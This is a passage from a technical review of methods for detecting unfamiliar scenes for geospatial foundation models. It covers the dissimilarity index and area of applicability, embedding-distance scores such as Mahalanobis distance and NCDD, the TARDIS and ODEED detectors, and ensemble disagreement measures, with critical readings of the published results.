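Each percentile covers one attribute, so checking them separately can miss an unusual combination. Suppose a scene shows a reservoir in a steep valley, with both slope and flooded area at the 80th percentile. Neither value would be flagged on its own. But steep ground rarely floods, so only 40 of the 250,000 reference locations might be at least as steep and at least as wet, compared with about 10,000 (4%) if the two attributes were unrelated.

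A percentile can also hide a gap in the training values of a single attribute. If half of a head's training images come from a coast below 50 metres and half from a plateau above 1,500 metres, a scene at 800 metres has an elevation percentile of 0.50. That percentile looks ordinary, although no training image is within 700 metres of the scene's elevation.

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, address both problems with a *dissimilarity index*, which considers all the attributes together. They developed it for models that predict environmental variables from maps. The calculation has four steps:

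1. Standardise each attribute by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each attribute by its importance in the trained model, so that attributes the model hardly uses have little effect.
3. Find the straight-line distance d_k from the new location k to the nearest training example.
4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training examples.

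DI_k = d_k / d̄

An index of 0 means that some training example has the same attributes as the new location. An index above 1 means that the new location differs more from its most similar training example than two training examples differ from each other on average.

In a simplified version of the reservoir example, half the training examples are steep and dry, with standardised values of (1, −1), and half are flat and wet, with values of (−1, 1). With both attributes weighted equally, the steep, wet scene at (1, 1) is 2 units from either group. Half of the training pairs are 0 apart and half are 2.83 apart, so the average distance is 1.41. Dividing 2 by this average gives an index of about 1.41, and the scene stands out clearly.

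### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma call the places where the index is below a threshold the *area of applicability*. The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which the user divides the training data into groups called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. For every training example, the user calculates the index from the nearest example outside its fold. The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. For instance, if the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.15 and 0.35, any value above 0.65 is an outlier.

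Cross-validation has measured the model's error on examples up to that distance from the rest of the training data, so the same average error should hold for new places that are no further away. In their preprint, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) instead used the 95th percentile of the values, which gave a threshold of 0.59 in their worked case, compared with 0.64 in the published version.

The area of applicability depends on how the user chooses the cross-validation folds. In one simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.019 and a small area of applicability, because nearly every point had a close neighbour in another fold. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors within the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so both estimates were roughly right. A map of the area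 of applicability is therefore useful only alongside the corresponding error estimate.

They tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true value at every location. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was much larger. In the case they examined most closely, the error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside. The index was less useful for ranking places within the area, where error estimates based on it explained, on average, only 21% of the variation in the true error.

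The simulations also favour the method, because the quantity to predict was an exact function of the climate data. Most errors therefore came from gaps in the training data. In real mapping, many errors come from clouds, poor labels or classes that look alike, and the index cannot detect these errors. Meyer and Pebesma warn that a large index does not necessarily mean a large error. They also note that taking the logarithm of an attribute leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can change the area of applicability considerably.

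The method needs some changes to work with HydroATLAS attributes and a GFM. A burn-scar head never receives elevation or slope as inputs, so it provides no importance values to use as their weights. Equal weights are a reasonable substitute, since removing the weights in the European case lowered the correlation between the index and the true error only from 0.71 to 0.62. The threshold also requires labels and folds, which the encoder's pretraining data does not have. The method is therefore best suited to the head's labelled data, while SHRUG-FM's percentiles and density describe the pretraining data.

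### One neighbour or many

The dissimilarity index uses only the nearest training example, so one isolated example counts as much as a hundred. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) propose counting all the training examples within the threshold distance. The count is 0 outside the area of applicability and at least 1 inside it.

The index and the count were each used to predict the error at different locations on a simulated map of Europe. With randomly placed training points, the predictions had an R² of 0.57 for the index and 0.74 for the count. With clustered points, the figures were 0.40 and 0.71. However, the count greatly overestimated the error in some areas. The simulation also had the same exact link between climate and outcome as the earlier ones.

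In a model of plant diversity in South America with 703 training sites, the index was low in the western Amazon, suggesting that the area was familiar, but the count showed that only a few similar sites supported the predictions there. Schumacher and colleagues could not check whether the errors in that area were larger because they had no complete map of the true values.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an R package that computes both measures, and *waywiser* (2023) describes another package that computes the index and the area of applicability. Calculating the distance from every pixel to every training example is slow on large maps, so Schumacher and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the training data.

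### Area of applicability with GFM embeddings

Ratsakatika and colleagues applied the method to GFM embeddings. They trained a classifier to find old-growth forest in part of Romania's Carpathian Mountains, using TESSERA's 128 numbers and six attributes for terrain and distance to roads and paths. With a threshold of 0.443, 98.4% of the forest in the study area fell inside the area of applicability, compared with 65% across the whole mountain range. Across the range, the share was at least 78% between 700 and 2,000 metres but only 18% below 400 metres, as expected, since the lowest point in the study area is 343 metres.

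Ratsakatika and colleagues stress that the 65% measures similarity to the training data, not accuracy, which they did not test outside the study area. In ordinary spatial cross-validation, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.84, compared with 0.21 for guessing. It fell to 0.73 when the researchers removed training forests within 10 km of the test area. Most of the Carpathians are much more than 10 km from the training forests, so 0.73 is the safer guide to accuracy even inside the area of applicability.

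The embeddings accounted for 87% of the total importance, but distance to an unpaved road was more important than any single embedding dimension. The feature-space distance calculation squares the importance weights, so one strong attribute counts for more than its share. Some forests may therefore fall outside the area partly because of their distance from a road, even if they resemble the training data from above.

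*Harvesting AlphaEarth* found that AlphaEarth's embeddings of the same crops differed markedly between two ecological regions of the United States, possibly because AlphaEarth was trained partly to reconstruct elevation and gravity, which vary by region and hardly change over time. An index based on such embeddings might flag a field because it is in a different region, even if the crop looks the same.

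*OT on the Map* (2026) works at a larger scale, measuring distances between whole countries and mapping where a model should transfer. For a model trained in the United States, its maps predict reliable transfer to Canada and Australia. This can help users choose where to collect training data, but a single figure for a country cannot identify the unusual scenes within it.

### Burn scars in the United States

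The first SHRUG-FM study, from November 2025, compared the physical attributes of locations with the model's failures. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues mapped their burn-scar model's F1 score across the United States and found a cluster of poor results in the south-east, in an area with low elevation, little pasture and relatively large rivers. The SSL4EO-S12 pretraining dataset also has few locations there.

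They then ranked scenes by single attributes and by the entropy of the model's predictions:

| Scenes discarded first | AURC | Risk at half coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Low elevation | 0.323 | 0.331 |
| High entropy | 0.344 | 0.186 |
| Large river area | 0.404 | 0.357 |
| Little pasture | 0.409 | 0.316 |

The results appear to come from the 263-scene test set, although the table does not identify the split. Half of 263 is 131.5, and entropy's risk of 0.1863 equals the average of two failure rates, 24 in 131 scenes and 25 in 132. The other risks fit the same pattern.

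Elevation has a slightly lower AURC than entropy, but this is weak evidence that it is a better signal. The table has no random baseline. In the later study, the random baseline for burn scars was about 0.33, and random orderings of 263 scenes would give AURCs with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so neither elevation nor entropy clearly differs from random. River area and pasture do worse than random, so the link between large rivers and failure in the south-east does not hold for the whole country.

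The comparison is much clearer at half coverage, where discarding the highest-entropy scenes leaves a failure rate of 19%, while discarding the lowest-lying scenes leaves 33%, about the same as discarding none. Entropy's poor AURC probably comes from burns that the model missed completely. The researchers measure uncertainty only where the model predicts a scar, and they note that the score does not cover scenes with no predicted scar. If those scenes rank among the most trustworthy, their failures count at nearly every level of coverage.

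Many large cities are near coasts and rivers, so a dataset built around cities probably includes plenty of low ground. Low elevation is therefore not necessarily unfamiliar. Ranking scenes by elevation tests whether maps of low-lying places fail more often, not whether maps of unusual places do. Converting the elevations to percentiles would not change the result, because the scenes would stay in the same order.

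A correlation between elevation and the accuracy of burn maps may not hold in another country, because elevation is a proxy for other conditions. Low ground in the south-eastern United States is often humid, with wetlands and fast-growing vegetation that can quickly hide a burn. In southern Portugal, low ground may be dry and open, and burns there may be easier to see. A rule learned from the American scenes that rejects maps of low ground would then discard good Portuguese maps.

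The American data cannot show which cause matters most either, because low elevation, wet landscapes and sparse pretraining data occur together in the south-east. Neighbouring scenes may also share weather and vegetation, so the cluster provides less evidence than the same number of independent scenes would. A user could check whether low-lying scenes still fail more often within each ecological region, then repeat the test with labelled burns from another country. The signal may well fail that test, since physical attributes and location density alone did no better than guessing in the later study's ablation.

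### When a familiar place changes

Like a coverage map, these physical layers do not show recent events. If a town floods, its elevation, slope and long-term average land cover in the database stay the same, so its score does too. HydroATLAS includes the smallest and largest areas that normally flood each year, which can identify a floodplain but do not show whether it is flooded at a given time.

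Fires and new buildings also make these layers out of date. The land-cover layer shows a burnt forest as forest until someone updates it, and SHRUG-FM's measure of human influence dates from 2009, so a suburb built since then may still count as countryside. These signals are therefore weakest for disaster mapping, where users most need to know about recent changes.

Weather data could help detect some changes. In *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals*, Mocharla and Patel (2026) matched each image in SSL4EO-S12 to that day's temperature, rainfall, sunlight, air pressure and soil moisture from ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather. They released the data to study what embeddings contain, but a user could calculate percentiles from it and flag a scene where the soil is much wetter than in almost any pretraining image. ERA5's grid cells are roughly 30 km wide,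 so this could reveal a wet week across a region but not which streets are flooded.

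## Signals from the model's embeddings

When a town floods, its satellite image changes, unlike maps of its terrain and land cover, so the embedding that the encoder computes from the image should change too. A detector can compare this embedding with those from the reference set and flag the scene if the embedding is far from all of them. This calculation needs no labels for the new scene and works with either reference set. The simplest methods differ mainly in how much of the reference set they keep.

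### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The most direct method keeps every reference embedding, finds the k closest to the new one and averages their distances:

nearest-neighbour distance = (1/k) × sum over the k nearest reference embeddings of ‖z − z_i‖

Here z is the new embedding, z_i is a reference embedding, and ‖ ‖ means straight-line distance. With k = 1, as in the dissimilarity index, a single corrupted reference image can make a strange scene look familiar. A large k can make a familiar scene look strange if the reference set has few others like it. For example, if the set contains only three glaciers, a fourth has close neighbours at k = 3 but not at k = 50. Satellite studies often use k = 5.

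Some studies compare embeddings by angle instead of distance. For AlphaEarth, both give the same nearest neighbours, because all its embeddings have length one and so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × the cosine of the angle.

However, this method needs more computing resources than the other two. The table compares all three for a hypothetical reference set of 250,000 images, one for each SSL4EO-S12 location. Each embedding has 384 numbers, the usual size for the small transformer in SHRUG-FM.

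| Method | Numbers to store | Multiplications per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 96 million | 96 million |
| Mahalanobis distance, one mean | 148,000 | 148,000 |
| 64 cluster centres | 25,000 | 25,000 |

A full nearest-neighbour search is practical for a few thousand scenes but not for a map scored pixel by pixel, since a country of 100,000 square kilometres has a billion 10-metre pixels. *ReMaD* (2026) rejects nearest-neighbour search partly because of the computation it requires on large datasets. Whether it is slower than Mahalanobis distance can depend on the size of the reference set and the software, though. On ordinary photographs, *COMBOOD* (2026) found nearest-neighbour distance faster and more accurate than Mahalanobis distance.

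### Mahalanobis distance

A difference of 2 means more in a number that hardly varies across the reference set than in one that varies widely. Mahalanobis distance allows for this, and for numbers that rise and fall together:

Mahalanobis distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the mean reference embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how closely each pair of numbers is related. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for (1, 1) and 4.47 for (1, −1), which is larger because the two numbers rarely have opposite signs in the reference set.

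The original method needs class labels because it calculates a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then measures the distance to the nearest class mean. That suits the labelled data used to train a head, but pretraining images have no class labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore uses one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole reference set, as in the formula above. It also adds a small constant to each variance to keep the matrix inverse stable.

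A single mean summarizes separate groups poorly. A scene whose embedding lies halfway between the centers of two equally sized groups can look ordinary, because it is at the overall mean and has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cites earlier tests in which Mahalanobis scores failed to separate some unfamiliar inputs, including simple synthetic ones.

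In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested Mahalanobis distance on aerial photographs. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on one dataset and tested them on another with the same classes. The accuracy of the smallest network, ResNet-18, fell from 98% to 84%. Mahalanobis distance separated the new images from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for softmax confidence. But its FPR95 was slightly worse, at 0.85 against 0.83, so it had no advantage at a strict threshold. It also took 3.7 milliseconds per image, about 15 times as long as softmax confidence, or about an hour for a million images, not counting the time to run the network.

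Statistical tests on batches of images did better. Almansour and Tonguz compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with the reference set, and most tests detected the shift more often as the window grew. Such tests can alert a user that this month's images differ from last year's, but they cannot identify the scenes responsible.

### Distance to 64 cluster centres

SHRUG-FM keeps only a summary of the pretraining data, which Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues make by running k-means on the pretraining embeddings. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each embedding to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members, until the assignments settle. They used 15 clusters in the 2025 version and 64 in the 2026 version, since adding more brought little improvement. A developer who cannot release pretraining images could still publish these centres.

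The first score is the distance to the nearest centre, adjusted for the size of the cluster:

d_k = ‖z − c_k‖ / s_k

normalised distance = smallest d_k over the 64 clusters

Here c_k is the centre of cluster k and s_k is its spread, such as the average distance of its members from the centre. A scene 6 units from the centre of a cluster with a spread of 2 has a normalised distance of 3. If the spread were 6, the normalised distance would be 1.

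The second score, the *nearest centroid distance deficit* (NCDD), measures how clearly a scene belongs to one cluster:

NCDD = (sum of d_k over the other 63 clusters) − 63 × (smallest d_k)

This is the same as subtracting the smallest distance from each of the others and adding up the gaps. With three clusters the multiplier is 2 instead of 63:

| Scene | Distances to the three centres | Normalised distance | NCDD |
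|---|---|---|---|
| Typical farmland | 0.8, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 9 − 1.6 = 7.4 |
| A mixture of landscapes | 3, 3.2, 3.5 | 3 | 6.7 − 6 = 0.7 |
| Unlike anything in the data | 10, 13, 14 | 10 | 27 − 20 = 7 |

The farmland is close to one centre and far from the other two, so its NCDD is high. The mixed scene is almost equally far from all three, so its NCDD is low. The last scene is far from all three centres, but its NCDD is almost as high as the farmland's because the gaps between its distances are almost as large. A detector needs both scores, because a cut-off of 5 on normalised distance would catch the last scene but miss the mixed one, while a cut-off of 3 on NCDD would catch the mixed scene but miss the last.

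NCDD can be even more misleading when clusters have different spreads. A scene 100 units from each of two cluster centres with spreads of 1 and 2 has normalised distances of 100 and 50, a gap of 50. At 200 units from each centre, the gap is 100, so NCDD rises even though the scene is further from all the data.

By this formula, a low NCDD means an unfamiliar scene. The 2025 version of SHRUG-FM is inconsistent about this. One caption describes a higher NCDD as a stronger warning, but a table in the same paper ranks scenes by minus NCDD, which makes a lower value the stronger warning. Anyone reusing the score should check its direction on a few obviously strange images. Scores computed with 15 and 64 clusters are also on different scales, but dividing them by 14 and 63 respectively largely fixes this.

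### Where NCDD came from

Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) developed the score in *NCDD* for images from inside the digestive tract. They trained a classifier on three healthy landmarks and wanted it to flag diseased tissue, which looks so much like healthy tissue that the distance to the nearest class was not enough. They argue that training pulls images of the same class together and pushes the classes apart, so a healthy image ends up near one class centre and far from the others. Diseased tissue was not in the training data, so it tends to fall between the centres.

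That reasoning applies only partly to a GFM. Its clusters come from k-means, which can split a gradual transition from savanna to woodland into several pieces, and training did not push those pieces apart. A scene on the border between two clusters is not wrongly flagged, because it loses only one of the 63 gaps. But a low score may mean only that the scene is close to the average of the whole dataset. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues favoured an encoder trained by contrastive learning partly because earlier work had found that such encoders separate groups more clearly.

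Researchers also found in 2025 that the burn-scar images were generally further from the cluster centres than the pretraining images. A threshold based on the pretraining images would therefore flag many burn scenes whether or not the model mapped them well. Some of that distance may come from the sensor, because the burn images have 30-metre pixels and the pretraining images have 10-metre pixels. Setting the threshold using scenes from the task itself is safer.

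Distance was a poor indicator of bad burn maps in that first test. When the researchers discarded the half of the scenes furthest from the centres, 49% of the remaining maps were failures, compared with about a third of all maps. This may be because a large fresh burn is unusual but easy to outline, while a faint one leaves the scene looking ordinary. NCDD was less misleading, but its AURC of 0.39 was no better than that of discarding scenes at random. In the later version, which has 64 clusters, NCDD's usefulness depends on the task.

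### TARDIS

Ekim and colleagues take a different approach with their detector, TARDIS. It uses unlabelled images from the places where the model will run and learns to tell them apart from the training data. It works with activations, the numbers that a network computes at any of its layers; an embedding is the activations at the encoder's last layer. The method has five steps:

1. Collect some of the model's training images and a sample of unlabelled images from the new places.
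2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer. Keep only the highest value in each channel, so that each image becomes a short list of numbers.
3. Set aside 30% of the images for validation and group the rest with k-means.
4. Work out the share of training images in each cluster. If it is at least 10%, label everything in the cluster in-distribution; otherwise, label it all out-of-distribution. These are *surrogate labels*, since nobody has checked them.
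5. Train a logistic classifier to predict the surrogate labels from the activations.

For each new image, the classifier then gives

probability of OOD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are the weights and offset it has learned.

For example, a cluster with 5 training images and 15 unlabelled ones has a training share of 25%, so all 20 images count as familiar. If a cluster has 1 training image and 19 unlabelled ones, the share is 5% and all 20 count as unfamiliar, including the training image.

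Whether a 10% threshold is suitable depends on the relative sizes of the two samples. With 500 training images and 1,200 unlabelled ones, training images make up 29% of the total. With 10,000 unlabelled images, they would make up under 5%, so most clusters would fall below the threshold even if the two sets looked identical. A user with a much larger unlabelled sample needs to subsample it or lower the threshold.

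### Results over 17 setups

Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on EuroSAT and on xBD, a collection of high-resolution images taken before and after disasters. In seven setups they changed the place, time or disaster type, and in each of the other ten they left out one EuroSAT class. They also trained the same classifier on true labels to show the best result it could reach.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, TARDIS | AUROC, true labels | FPR95, TARDIS |
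|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Floods in Nepal | Floods in the US Midwest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Santa Rosa fire | Woolsey fire | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Earthquake in Mexico | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Nine land-cover classes | Rivers | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nine land-cover classes | Highways | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The surrogate labels work well. In 13 of the 17 setups, their AUROC did not differ significantly from that of true labels. Highways are the clearest failure, and better labels would not fix this, because even true labels gave an AUROC of only 0.63. The classifier's input activations contained little that distinguished highways.

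The choice of layer also makes a large difference. In the European test with true labels, FPR95 ranged from 0.09 at one middle layer to 0.77 at the last convolutional layer. The researchers picked the best layer for each setup using true labels, which a user would not have. People who use precomputed embeddings receive only the final output, so they cannot try an earlier layer.

### TARDIS and its rivals

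The paper compares TARDIS with five other detectors. Two use the network's output: softmax confidence, and an energy score that combines all the class scores before softmax. A third is Mahalanobis distance. ReAct clips unusually high activations before calculating a score. NAP reduces each activation to on or off and counts how many differ from the closest pattern in the training data. These are the average AUROCs in the paper:

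| Detector | Unseen class | Changed place, time or disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ReAct | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| NAP | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| TARDIS | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The table's last row does not match the individual results, which average about 0.88 for TARDIS on unseen classes and 0.95 on the other shifts. Even the classifier trained on true labels averages only 0.91 and 0.96, below the figures in the table. The rivals' averages may contain the same discrepancy, so the table does not establish a ranking. The paper also reports that removing the final classifier lowered AUROC for rivers from 0.97 to 0.79, but TARDIS scores 0.81 for rivers in the main results, so the classifier may add less than that drop suggests.

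TARDIS also had the advantage of access to unlabelled images from the new distribution, whereas competing methods normally use only the training data. It therefore works well for users who have already collected images of the region they want to map, but is less suitable for the first image of a sudden disaster. Ekim and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a fair number of unlabelled images and that users must update the clusters from time to time.

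### A run over the whole world

For a larger trial, the researchers used Fields of the World, a dataset of farm-field boundaries from 24 regions, and a U-Net trained on it. They took 500 patches from the training set and 1,200 random patches of land from around the world, each with one image from the planting season and one from the harvest. They grouped the patches into 150 clusters, which is 0.3 times the number of training patches, although the paper describes it as 0.3 times the number of unlabelled patches.

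TARDIS most often flagged deserts in Australia, the Sahara and Patagonia, and icy places such as Iceland's glaciers. This makes sense because the training data shows farmland with moderate rainfall. As with the flood mapper's dunes, though, the model may still map an unusual scene correctly.

Once the activations are available, the classifier takes 0.003 seconds per patch, or under four hours for mainland Africa. But the activations came from the first block of the U-Net's decoder, so the user has to run the whole encoder on every patch first. Screening a continent therefore adds much more than four hours of computing time unless the user is making the map anyway.

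In the trial's one comparison with accuracy, the detector's scores on the dataset's own images were less concentrated at one end of the scale in countries where the field model did badly, such as Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam. This pattern comes from a small number of countries, and it cannot show which maps within a country are wrong.

### Recognising a region is not predicting an error

A detector can get a high AUROC by recognising any difference between two places, such as soil colour or roof style, even if that difference doesn't affect the task. In one run of the experiment with Hurricane Matthew and the Mexican earthquake, the detector separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, yet the building model was still 77% accurate in Mexico. Flagging nearly every Mexican image warns the user about the region, but it doesn't help an analyst decide which images to check first.

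The networks in these tests were not GFMs either. Ekim and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and trained the whole network on land cover or building tasks, so the results may not carry over to a frozen GFM encoder.

### Reconstructing the image instead

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, compared a distance signal with their detector ODEED, which does not use embeddings. ODEED relies on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It follows a fixed equation that makes the image noisier step by step, rather than adding random noise as diffusion models often do, and then follows the equation backwards to reconstruct the image. If the network had learned the equation perfectly, the reconstruction would match the original. The errors should be larger for unfamiliar images, so the score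 is the difference between the original and the reconstruction.

They measured that difference with mean squared error (MSE), which compares the images pixel by pixel, and LPIPS, which compares features from another neural network to approximate how similar two images look to people. The test images show floods in Germany and Louisiana, and the diffusion models were trained only on images from before the floods. The table gives AUROC for Germany first and Louisiana second. The last column uses the five nearest neighbours in the final layer of a network trained to map roads and buildings.

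| Familiar and unfamiliar images | ODEED, MSE | ODEED, LPIPS | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the flood | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.76 |
| Without and with visible flooding | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.54 |
| Home region and the other region | 0.41, 0.61 | 0.54, 0.68 | 0.94, 0.81 |

ODEED is much better than nearest-neighbour distance at finding floods but much worse at recognising a new region. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that the diffusion model generalises well enough to reconstruct ordinary images from other regions. A model trained on Germany and one trained on Louisiana both separated images from before and after the Louisiana flood with an AUROC of 0.95, which supports this explanation. The model trained on Germany had larger reconstruction errors overall, however, so a user would have to set a new threshold for each region.

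The first row may overstate how well ODEED detects floodwater, because images from two dates can also differ in season, light and haze. The second row is a better test, although its labels count a patch as flooded only if water covers a road or building. The user must also choose the difference measure in advance, and the better choice varies between rows. On the simpler task of finding cloudy images, a basic diffusion score had an AUROC of 0.85, slightly below the 0.88 from average brightness alone.

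Each diffusion model took about 48 hours to train, and scoring an image usually takes 20 steps in each direction. This requires far more computation than a distance calculation. The study did not test whether either score predicts mapping errors.

### Do rigid embeddings hide unfamiliar scenes?

GFM embeddings keep much of their arrangement when images are damaged, so the distances between them might not reveal the damage. But even a small shift in the embeddings may be detectable, depending on its direction.

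Lehmann and colleagues measured how many directions the embeddings vary in, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is proportional to the variance of the embeddings in one direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. On clean images, the ratio averaged about 13 for the GFMs and 31 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs, so GFM embeddings hardly vary in most directions.

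Suppose haze moves an embedding by 1 unit in a direction where the reference set has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the main directions have a standard deviation of 10. Straight-line distance would barely change, but Mahalanobis distance would count the shift as 10 standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance could therefore, in principle, suit rigid embeddings better than the other two methods. However, small variances are hard to estimate, and errors in them would cause false alarms.

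Large shifts in an embedding can also go undetected. Lehmann's team compared each damaged image with its own clean version, which a user does not have. Thick cloud over a forest could move the image's embedding far from its clean position but close to snow scenes in the reference set, so the distance to its nearest neighbours would be small. The team considers signals from embeddings more promising than confidence but did not test any as detectors. A test could score clean and cloudy images with all three distances and check whether AUROC is lower for the more rigid encoders.

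### Tests on AlphaEarth and TESSERA embeddings

Two papers from late 2026 examine distances between real GFM embeddings. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) found that the rank correlation between ground distance and embedding distance was 0.75 for AlphaEarth and 0.42 for TESSERA v1.1. Predicting coordinates from the embeddings gave a median error of 145 km for AlphaEarth and 175 km for TESSERA. A large embedding distance may therefore partly reflect that a scene is in another region, which is a particular concern with AlphaEarth.

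Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) found in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that only 9% of the variation in a typical AlphaEarth dimension occurs within a patch 640 metres wide, and that places have to be about 1,240 km apart before their values are mostly unrelated. Most dimensions also mix several kinds of land cover. If one dimension is high for both forest and irrigated cropland, a cropland pixel can be close to forest training pixels, and a distance check will miss the difference.

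The researchers tried to separate these mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a much longer list of mostly zeros (for example, 1,024 numbers with about 16 nonzero). They then tested whether distance predicts errors, which TARDIS and ODEED's developers had not tested scene by scene. They trained simple linear models to predict tree height or elevation, applied them to pixels increasingly far from the training data in space or climate, and measured each pixel's average distance to its five nearest training pixels. They ran 88 such tests for each target and calculated the rank correlation between distance and error in each test.

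For tree height, distances between the sparse lists ranked the errors better than distances between the original embeddings in 77 of the 88 tests with AlphaEarth and 75 with TESSERA. The median correlation rose by 0.17 and 0.21, respectively. The sparse lists did not help for elevation. For tree height, an untrained, random sparse code did as well as the trained autoencoder with AlphaEarth and gave about a third of its gain with TESSERA.

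The two distances also disagree about individual pixels. With Europe left out of training, the sparse version placed 526 of 6,910 pixels outside the area of applicability that the original version had placed inside, and placed 271 inside that the original had placed outside, so neither is consistently more cautious. Benson and colleagues consider the method a research idea rather than a finished tool, and recommend checking it against known errors for every new target.

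Embedding distances cannot detect a change in the relationship between embeddings and the quantity being predicted. If the same embedding corresponds to 20-metre trees in the training region and 30-metre trees in the new one, the distance is zero but the prediction is 10 metres too low. Detecting that error requires height measurements from the new region.

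## Signals from disagreement between models

A user can check whether an unfamiliar scene affects the prediction by training several task heads on the same encoder and comparing their maps. Distances between embeddings cannot show this because they do not depend on the task head. If the heads agree on familiar scenes but disagree on a new one, the labelled data did not determine the prediction there. The comparison needs no labels for the new scene, and the encoder still runs only once per image.

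Few researchers use disagreement between models to detect out-of-distribution inputs to GFMs. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), an evaluation of 89 models, found that none of the 63 accessible ones offers an estimate of uncertainty, and attributes this more to priorities than to technical difficulty. In *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) audited 137 studies of floods, wildfires and other hazards. Only 16 used any uncertainty method, and four of those used ensembles.

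### Several predictions from one encoder

A deep ensemble consists of several heads trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. A bootstrap ensemble also gives each head its own sample of the labelled images, drawn with replacement, so some images repeat and others are missing. Each image has about a 37% chance of being left out of a given head's sample. Suppose only one of the 485 burn-scar training images shows a burnt wetland. In an ensemble of ten, about four heads would be trained without it, so the heads are likely to disagree about other burnt wetlands.

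Monte Carlo dropout needs only one head. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and normally stops once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards and runs the head several times on the same image, with different units off each time. This avoids training and storing extra heads, but ten passes take about as long as running ten heads. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* warns that Monte Carlo dropout systematically underestimates uncertainty, because the passes explore only a narrow range of possible weights.

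Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues tested ten bootstrapped decoders and ten dropout passes on burn scars. Adaptive calibration error, in the last column, is like expected calibration error (ECE) but puts an equal number of predictions in each bin.

| Head | F1 | ECE | Adaptive calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decoder | 0.73 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
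| Ensemble of ten | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

The ensemble makes the best maps, but its calibration ranks best on one measure and worst on the other. The researchers prefer the adaptive measure because most pixels are unburnt, which leaves some of the ordinary measure's bins nearly empty. The rise in F1 from 0.73 for the single decoder to 0.85 for the ensemble is suspiciously large for averaging alone, so the single decoder may have come from a poor training run.

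### Ambiguity and disagreement

Two heads can produce the same average probability for very different reasons. Entropy makes it possible to separate them. For a set of class probabilities p,

H(p) = − sum over classes of p × log₂ p

With two classes, H is 1 when both have a probability of 0.5 and 0 when the head is certain. If p̄ is the average of the heads' probabilities, then

mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the heads

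The first term, *predictive entropy*, is the uncertainty of the combined prediction. The second, *average entropy*, is the average uncertainty of the heads' individual predictions. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mutual information, which is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the heads. The table shows this calculation for two heads and three pixels.

| Probability of water from each head | Mean | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
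|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first pixel might lie on a shoreline, half water and half land. Both heads predict about 0.5, and more training labels would not remove the ambiguity. On the second pixel, the heads make confident but opposite predictions because they have learned different rules, so labels from similar scenes could help. The mean is 0.5 in both cases and cannot distinguish them. On the third pixel, the heads agree, so mutual information is zero whether they are right or wrong.

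For quantities such as tree height, each head can predict a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the ambiguity in the data, and the variance of the means estimates the disagreement between the heads. If two heads predict means of 20 and 30 metres, each with a variance of 4, the ambiguity is 4 and the disagreement is 25.

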